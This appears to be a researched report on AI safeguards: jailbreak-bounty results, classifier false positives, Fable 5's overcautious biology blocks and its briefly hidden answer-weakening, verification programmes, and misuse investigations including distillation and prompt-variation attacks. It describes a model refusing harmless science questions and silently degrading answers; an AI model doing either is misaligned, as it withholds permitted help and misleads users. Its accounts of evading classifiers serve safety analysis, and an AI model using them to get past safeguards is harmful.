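The team measured false positives through a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic but its decisions do not reach users. Over one month, the classifier flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations.

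The table gives the results for all four systems. The intervals come from a standard calculation on the published counts, explained below.

| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
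| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Probe and language model (finished system) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The finished system's 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the first row of the table, which is for the same team's rebuilt version of the older design. That is a fairer baseline than the original classifiers' 0.38%, which Anthropic uses to describe an 87% drop. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations with a filter for chemical weapons only, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that a broader filter flagged. The finished system refused more than the two intermediate ones, and its clearest advantage over them is that it uses far less compute.

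### What one vulnerability can establish

Cunningham and colleagues call the finished system the most robust of the four because it has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query. That rate rests on a single event. If each query has the same small, independent chance of exposing a vulnerability, the total follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The interval then contains every expected total, μ, that is reasonably compatible with what happened. For one event, its upper and lower ends solve:

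e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 5.57

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 0.025

The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one vulnerability in 7.8 million queries to one in 36,000. If the rate were one in 36,000, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries, and if it were one in 7.8 million, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing any.

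All four intervals in the table overlap. One more vulnerability found in the finished system would have doubled its rate to 0.010 per thousand queries, worse than both intermediate systems. If the finished system were no better than the cascade, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of one or none.

The evidence against the oldest design, which used separate classifiers, is stronger but not overwhelming. At that design's vulnerability rate, the finished system's round would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Pooling the three later systems strengthens the comparison, since they all use exchange classifiers, which judge an answer together with its prompt. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the underlying rates were equal, chance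 would favour the later systems this strongly about 4.5% of the time. The counts therefore give moderate support to the switch to exchange classifiers and almost none to a ranking among the three systems that use them.

Even these calculations are too generous, because queries aren't independent. A participant may send thousands of variations on one idea, and a good idea may lead to several successful reports.

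The rounds differed in more than the classifiers. The guarded model changed twice. Before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. It also gave participants the old questions with their scoring checklists, and replaced limited credits with free access. The checklists probably made attackers more efficient, which would make the later systems look weaker. Free access may have had the opposite effect, because encouraging people to send more queries for each idea lowers the rate per thousand queries. The team excluded users whom the classifiers refused at most 5% of the time, assuming they were using the free model for something else.

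Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model matters little, because the earlier research found that a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on the classifier. This is plausible, but the bounty rounds can't confirm it because no round tested the same classifier on two models.

Discovery times are also inconclusive. By the participants' account, the four attacks that got the oldest system to answer every question took an average of 27 hours to develop. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find. The finished system has the longest minimum time of the four, at 30 hours, but that figure comes from a single vulnerability, so it is also the average and the maximum.

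### Attackers outside the bounty programme

A bounty's results depend on its participants' time and tools. In the cascade's round, no single attack got answers to all the questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic's announcement that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak referred to the finished system. Given the cascade's history, this is better read as a result about the attackers so far than as proof that no universal jailbreak exists. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since reported universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

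Since skilled attackers usually succeed eventually, the effort they need is often a more informative measure than whether they succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but it also reports a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. A model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so models do not become safe by default as they become more capable. Davies attributes the greater resistance to investment in safeguards.

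The protection is also uneven. In Davies's figures, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. This fits with developers concentrating their strongest classifiers on a few catastrophic risks, and it means readers can infer little about protection against fraud or harassment from results for weapons questions.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The team was worried by this gap because an attacker might find a method that reduces accuracy less.

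### Why most flags can be wrong

When harmful exchanges are rare (a low base rate), most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is very low.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier flags 5,000 exchanges, including 9 of the harmful ones. These numbers are assumed, although 5,000 in 10 million matches the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's finished system. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is:

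precision = harmful exchanges flagged / all exchanges flagged = 9 / 5,000 = 0.18%

This classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Because there are about a million harmless exchanges for every harmful one, 4,991 of every 5,000 flags are mistakes. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only nine in every 10 million harmless exchanges.

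If 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful instead of 10, the same classifier would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag about 4,990 harmless ones. Its precision would rise to about 15% only because harmful exchanges were more common.

Low precision may be acceptable for blocking an answer if the nine harmful exchanges are serious enough and the other users lose only one reply. But a flag from an imprecise classifier is a poor basis for concluding that a particular user meant harm. The actual precision of Anthropic's system is unknown, because Cunningham and colleagues report the share of traffic it flags but not how many of those flags are correct.

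### False positives in scientific work

A false-positive rate averaged over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins or pathogens, so the errors mainly affect people whose work is close to a restricted subject.

Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models, but 26% of those from GPQA, which is much more specialised. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude declined 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

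It isn't clear how far the newer design has solved this. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than ordinary text classifiers did. In the finished system a second classifier can overrule the probe, but the paper gives no separate false-positive rate for scientists.

A researcher encountered such a mistake in September 2026, as described in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). The researcher asked several models about a laboratory method for clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes from the DNA in a patient's sample. The method removes human cells so that their DNA doesn't mask the microbial DNA. Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards flagged the session, and the model gave no answer. The previous model, Opus 5, and four open-weight models did answer. A molecular biologist who had written the question graded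 the answers, giving 85% to the two best, both from open-weight models, and 75% to Opus 5.

One question with one grader can't show how often this happens. The same post describes Opus refusing to explain the structure of DNA the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. This inconsistency is harder to plan around than a strict rule because a laboratory can't predict which part of its work a filter will interrupt.

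### General-purpose moderation tools

Outside researchers can test general-purpose tools such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard directly.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) needed an automatic way to judge whether a model's answer was harmful, so they compared several tools with two people's labels for 600 answers. OpenAI's endpoint and the second and third versions of Llama Guard agreed with the labels about 80% of the time. The first Llama Guard and Google's Perspective API, an older tool for scoring abusive comments, agreed less than 73% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, since the labels followed its usage policy.

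In another check, people reviewed 400 texts that OpenAI's endpoint had flagged and agreed with it on every one. That result doesn't measure the endpoint's precision on ordinary traffic. The texts came from a pool of 2,500 that the researchers had generated with a model chosen because it would comply with harmful requests. Nearly everything in such a pool is likely to be harmful, so even an inaccurate classifier would seldom be wrong when it flagged a text.

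Chu and colleagues found that the detection rates of four external safeguards fell by at least 25 percentage points when harmful passages were part of longer, mostly harmless texts. They switched to human labels for this part of their research because the automatic labels had become unreliable.

Moderation classifiers make both kinds of error on hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they flagged some harmless speech about particular groups and missed some hateful speech. It also cites earlier work in which Perspective over-flagged text from LGBTQIA+ communities and counter-speech (replies that oppose hatred). Such text often contains the same words as the abuse it discusses.

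People disagree about such cases too, which limits how accurate any tool can appear. For *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers and the moderators of the social network Bluesky judged whether posts were rude. Any two of these human judges agreed on 83% to 92% of posts. Seven language models given a one-line definition of rudeness agreed with the moderators on 84% to 91%, about as often as the human judges agreed with each other.

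Three of those models had open weights and were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Across tests for rudeness, intolerance and threats, they caught 81% to 97% of the posts that broke the rules and correctly passed 91% to 100% of the others. The closed models caught 72% to 98% and correctly passed 93% to 99%. For this kind of moderation, at least, a small forum could get similar results without sending its members' posts to another company.

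In the same experiment, the researchers sent abusive posts to the models for classification, but Microsoft's Azure service treated many of the prompts as harmful and blocked them. For each of the three models reached through Azure, it blocked between 130 and 138 posts in the rudeness and intolerance tests and between 255 and 324 in the threat test. Chou and colleagues counted every blocked post as judged to break the rules, so the accuracy they report for the Azure models is partly the accuracy of Microsoft's filter. Google's filter blocked one post in the rudeness test and none in the other two.

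## What happens when a request is flagged

Once a classifier flags an exchange, the provider chooses a response, which determines how much harm a mistaken flag does. Withholding one answer from a student, who can rephrase the question, does much less harm than cutting off a security team's main tool during an attack.

### The possible responses

The simplest response is to refuse. A program that uses Claude through the API receives the refusal as a normal reply, not an error, with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that monitoring tools that look only for errors will miss these refusals. A user who is wrongly refused gets no answer, but knows about the refusal and can reword the request or try another service.

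A service can also stop partway through an answer. The user sees a fragment, which Anthropic tells developers to discard, and the customer pays for the prompt and the text already sent. The damage can be worse when the model is working as an agent. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) point out in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the stop may cut a command to a software tool in half, leaving text that no program can read.

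With fallback, a less capable model handles the flagged request. In Claude's apps, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model wrote the reply, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A wrong flag may lower the quality of that answer and later ones, because the app keeps using the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again, since the original message is still in the conversation. If the user has turned fallback off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or choose a weaker model.

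A service can also pause a task for review. If OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task on GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may ask the user to review the action before continuing. Through the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious link to security. The interruption is brief if someone is watching, but an agent left running overnight may stop after ten minutes and do nothing more until someone checks it in the morning.

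Providers can restrict the account as well as the request. The user may see a message that access is temporarily limited, or may just get more refusals. A mistaken restriction affects everything the person asks on the subject. A provider can also ask for proof of a legitimate purpose, which means an application form, an identity check and a wait. People who have a legitimate purpose but can't document it stay blocked.

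All of these responses are visible to the user, at least in part. In June 2026, Anthropic briefly tried one that was not.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws that only about 40 organisations received access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). On June 9, the company released a successor to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with strict classifiers.

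When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. The same rule covered suspected distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The filter caught most biology and chemistry requests, harmless or not. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become useful in real laboratory work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, a task Anthropic had not trained them for.

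Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though the same question soon worked normally.

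### The hidden safeguard

Fable's system card, a 319-page safety document, described another safeguard that the launch announcement had left out. It applied to requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Examples included designing AI chips and infrastructure for training a model across many machines. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user.

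*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after launch, quotes in full the passage where Anthropic listed three methods the safeguards might use. They could alter the prompt, add steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model by training relatively few weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

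Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The system card argued that a technical barrier would also stop developers who were willing to break those terms and might build powerful systems without comparable safeguards.

The researcher Nathan Lambert called the statement "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". According to Fortune (2026), a common complaint was that a tool should either do the job or make clear that it won't.

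One practical problem, according to the essay, is that people can't report a wrong flag they don't know about, and such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. Another is that the company could widen the restriction without anyone outside being sure that it had. And although only three requests in 10,000 might get a weakened answer, any AI researcher who got a poor one would have to wonder whether it was deliberate. The essay reports that several safety researchers were hesitant to use Fable because much safety research resembles frontier development.

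One argument for hiding the safeguard is security. A visible flag immediately shows an attacker that an attempt has failed, and automated attacks can use that signal to improve the next one. Slightly worse code is a much weaker signal. The essay's objection is that Anthropic used visible notices for biology and cybersecurity, where the dangers seem more serious, even though hiding the safeguard supposedly works so well.

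Readers of the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would fool a foreign laboratory. One expected its staff to learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that people who had never seen the full model's answers would have nothing to compare them with. If that reply is right, it also supports the critics, because an academic flagged by mistake could not tell that the answers had been weakened either.

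Anthropic backed down late on June 10. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in an apology (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic said flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and national security. It argued that Claude should not help adversaries erode the American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. The software developer Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the laboratory with the best model should be barred from using it to advance frontier AI, while everyone else should have access.

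WinBuzzer (2026) also noted drawbacks to making the safeguards visible: the new ones might be easier to probe and might flag more harmless requests while the classifiers improved. One person commenting on the essay had already been downgraded to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The commenter wrote that Opus did the work so well that only the notice revealed the switch. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that hidden downgrades could easily have gone unnoticed.

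### The safety margin

After learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone three days after the launch. Fable returned on July 1.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

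Fable can block a request even if weaker models could do the task. Such requests fall within the safety margin, a band of requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless but blocks because its classifiers make mistakes.

Suppose a classifier scores risk from 0 to 100 and can be wrong by up to 20 points. The developer wants to block every request with a true risk of 60 or more. Such a request could score as low as 40, so the threshold has to be 40. The classifier will then also block many requests with a true risk below 60, and occasionally one as low as 20.

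The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak. If an attack lowers every score by 15 points, some requests just above 60 will get through, but none above 75. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as minor in this sense because it only got requests within the margin through. No margin would protect against a universal jailbreak, which would give access to the whole restricted area.

Fable's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model, which explains many of the harmless requests it flagged. Some of these flags were ordinary errors, but Anthropic had decided in advance to accept others.

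### The August and September revisions

Anthropic narrowed the biology margin in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and give clinicians more help.

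The 85% figure measures how often Fable falls back, not how many of the remaining flags are mistaken. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later applied the same percentage to a narrower group, harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but gave no detection rate.

Research biologists gained little, because Fable still routes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic defends this by saying that dangerous and beneficial work can look the same. For example, scientists grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

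This also affects what counts as an error. If Fable refuses to help a vaccine researcher with virology, Anthropic wouldn't count the flag as a false positive, because the classifier followed its policy. The false-positive rate in biology can therefore be low even when the classifier blocks a lot of legitimate work.

Fable 5.1, released in September, relaxed the cybersecurity rules. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to Opus.

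Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their benchmark scores gives a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

### Fable's current rules

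By December 2026, Fable 5.2 had joined the earlier versions under the same rules. These are the main categories:

| Request | Model that answers after a flag | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier language-model development | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | None | Yes |

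The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block. Opus has its own classifiers and may refuse as well, but SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene roughly 85% less often than Fable 5's. That figure is unrelated to the biology revision.

At launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a request blocked before any output. It now charges for these requests in three categories, to make large-scale attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It chose those three because it measures few false positives in them, but a customer whose request is wrongly flagged still pays. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked prompt of 100,000 tokens costs up to $1. If Opus then answers, the customer also pays for that, minus a credit for the cost of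 caching the conversation a second time.

When a request is flagged, Claude's apps automatically switch to another model, but API developers have to request this fallback. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends or list up to three of their choice. If they haven't set up fallback, a flagged request ends in a refusal. If a streamed answer is flagged partway through, the second model continues from the text already sent, but if the answer isn't streamed, the second model starts again.

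The API also stores a record of the fallback for about an hour and sends later messages in that conversation straight to the weaker model. This saves the customer from paying for attempts that would probably fail again, but one mistaken flag can downgrade a whole working session.

### GPT-6 Astra's access limits

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI relied more on the model's own refusals for protection. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

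Those tests contain only requests that the model should refuse, so they don't show how often it refuses honest users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports fewer needless refusals in a separate set of difficult conversations. Before launch, however, the company expected Astra's safeguards to cause defenders more friction than it ultimately wanted.

The limits also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic's Fable classifiers respond mainly to the content of a request, which avoids judging ordinary users' character but blocks more of them. OpenAI's approach can avoid blocking most users, but it is harder on anyone it misjudges.

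OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers of access for advanced security work. Blue is for most defenders, and Red is for specialists who develop exploits or test systems by attacking them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's models completed advanced requests of the kind Red is meant for. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, which removed the external filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only under Red, completed 95.0%.

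The external filters made almost no difference for these requests, because the model's own training stopped them. A provider therefore can't open up a model to specialists just by switching off its moderation. Blue may still be useful, since most defensive work is less extreme than these requests.

OpenAI restricts Astra further, keeping the standard safeguards for Blue users and reducing refusals only under Red. It suggests that Blue users who need fewer refusals choose GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna instead, and says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

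*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that Google also keeps its most capable cybersecurity configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash in a separate access tier. It is unclear whether the same arrangement applies to Gemini 4, which Google has since released.

### Verification programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, each with looser safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

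| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

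Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Red teams must provide more evidence. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier. Members must accept data retention, with some exceptions, and no tier permits extortion or denial-of-service attacks. Approved users may still have permitted work blocked.

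Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards for biologists and leaves the others in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply. OpenAI has a similar program for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

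Approval can be quick. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic's programme the same afternoon. The researcher sees this as the system working, because a company can find out who is asking when a filter can't.

That is close to the best case. A defender who first runs into a block during a break-in may lose two days waiting for approval, while criminals use whatever tools they have without waiting. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's higher tiers, however skilled they are, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. OpenAI concedes that its filters can block legitimate defence, yet it justifies Daybreak by arguing that defenders have little time left to prepare.

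Both companies have responded mainly by giving more people access. OpenAI said in April that it would expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In August it also let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 and promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Neither company has agreed to drop the checks, because the same exploit works for a defender testing a system and a criminal breaking into it.

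Individual Daybreak members need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and the programme isn't open in every region. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some people's Blue access, apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval.

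## Monitoring accounts over time

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to do ordinary purchasing tasks, such as finding suppliers, drafting requests for price quotes and preparing tender documents. The manager also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this kind of misuse particularly hard to catch because each request seems mundane. The company detected the pattern and banned the account afterwards.

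Real-time classifiers judge one exchange at a time, so they can miss such a pattern even when they work as designed. In another case, a Chinese app studio instructed Claude to play characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation that Anthropic sampled. No single exchange showed how the studio made money from the deception. Anthropic later discovered the network and banned its accounts.

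A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, spreading the project over many sessions so that no single session would reveal its purpose. Filters blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's investigators eventually found and banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

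To detect attacks spread across several requests, a provider has to keep prompts and answers for a while. Software can then search them for a series of related requests or for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, hoping that one will get through. Hundreds of variations from the same source are clearly an attack, even though any one of them might look like an oddly worded question.

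### From detection to a ban

Investigations at the company have six steps, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*: detection, investigation, attribution, disruption, strengthening the safeguards and sharing the findings.

Leads can come from automated tools, enforcement staff or outsiders. A tip from OpenAI about banned users returning to its platform led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to an account producing material for a pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic.

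Investigators then review the activity and try to identify who is behind it. Users sometimes reveal this themselves. Operators in Iran hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. Shared equipment can also connect accounts. About 70 news sites that looked independent used the same hosting setup, which investigators traced to one Claude account and a French advertising agency. Other attributions are much weaker. Anthropic judged, with only low confidence, that a person who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

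Banning one account does little against someone who has spares, so Anthropic tries to ban every account it can link to an operation. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic expected that person to return and built detectors for the operation's characteristic behaviour.

Companies can also use the findings to improve their real-time filters. Anthropic used its weapons investigations to improve its safeguards, and recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. These classifiers may stop a similar project at its first request, whereas the investigators arrived after the original users had got many of their answers. Sharing the findings helps when an operation uses several companies' models. The dating studio, for example, used models from other developers to suggest replies and create images.

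### Anthropic's September 2026 report

All these cases come from a report on activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The users used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt at distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. Fable's stricter filters may explain part of this, but Anthropic did not release Fable until June 2026, about six months into the period.

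Five cases concern biological research. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and does not claim that the researchers meant harm.

| Research | Did a filter stop it? | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Yes, the filter blocked every exchange about the original grant application | The block prompted an investigation |
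| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Partly: filters on stronger models confined the work to two of the weakest | Investigators found it after weeks of use |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | No | Investigators found it afterwards |
| Designing new molecules from animal venoms | Largely not, by design | Investigators found it afterwards |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely not, by design | Investigators found it afterwards |

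In the chikungunya case, a request blocked by a filter led Anthropic to investigate a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator was back within days, and the research continued. The platform began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, while Claude helped edit papers from the same research, which now described the changes to the virus in milder terms.

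In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and much less than a stronger model could have given. The orthopoxvirus researcher had access to a far better model, Opus 5, which drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The filter let it through because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening a virus.

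The filter is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The venom and toxin projects fell outside that purpose because their users were experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably separate the two uses and that verification programmes are the only safe way to offer such capabilities.

Anthropic said it banned the venom and toxin researchers because they had used Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country wouldn't have broken that rule. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

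### Stolen keys and copied answers

A program that uses a hosted model identifies itself with an API key, a secret string tied to a customer's account. Someone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the provider records the activity as the customer's.

A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with the owners' own. Filters did not stop the hacktivist from breaking into at least 14 of 42 targets before Anthropic's investigators disrupted the operation. Separately, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and investigators again found the activity afterwards.

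Another group stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Anthropic says the thieves in these cases took the keys from its customers' systems, not its own.

Checking a customer's identity when the account is opened doesn't help much here, because the customer is genuine. The provider has to notice when the account starts behaving differently, so it needs a record of how the account behaved before.

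The largest operations in the report are distillation campaigns, which Anthropic attributes to seven laboratories based in China. It counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is around 850 a day per account, which a busy programming agent could plausibly produce, so the campaign was much easier to recognise across accounts than from any single one. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

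Filters stopped some of this copying. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests designed to extract Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using what had worked, which investigators later uncovered. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity skills after the safeguards interfered. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

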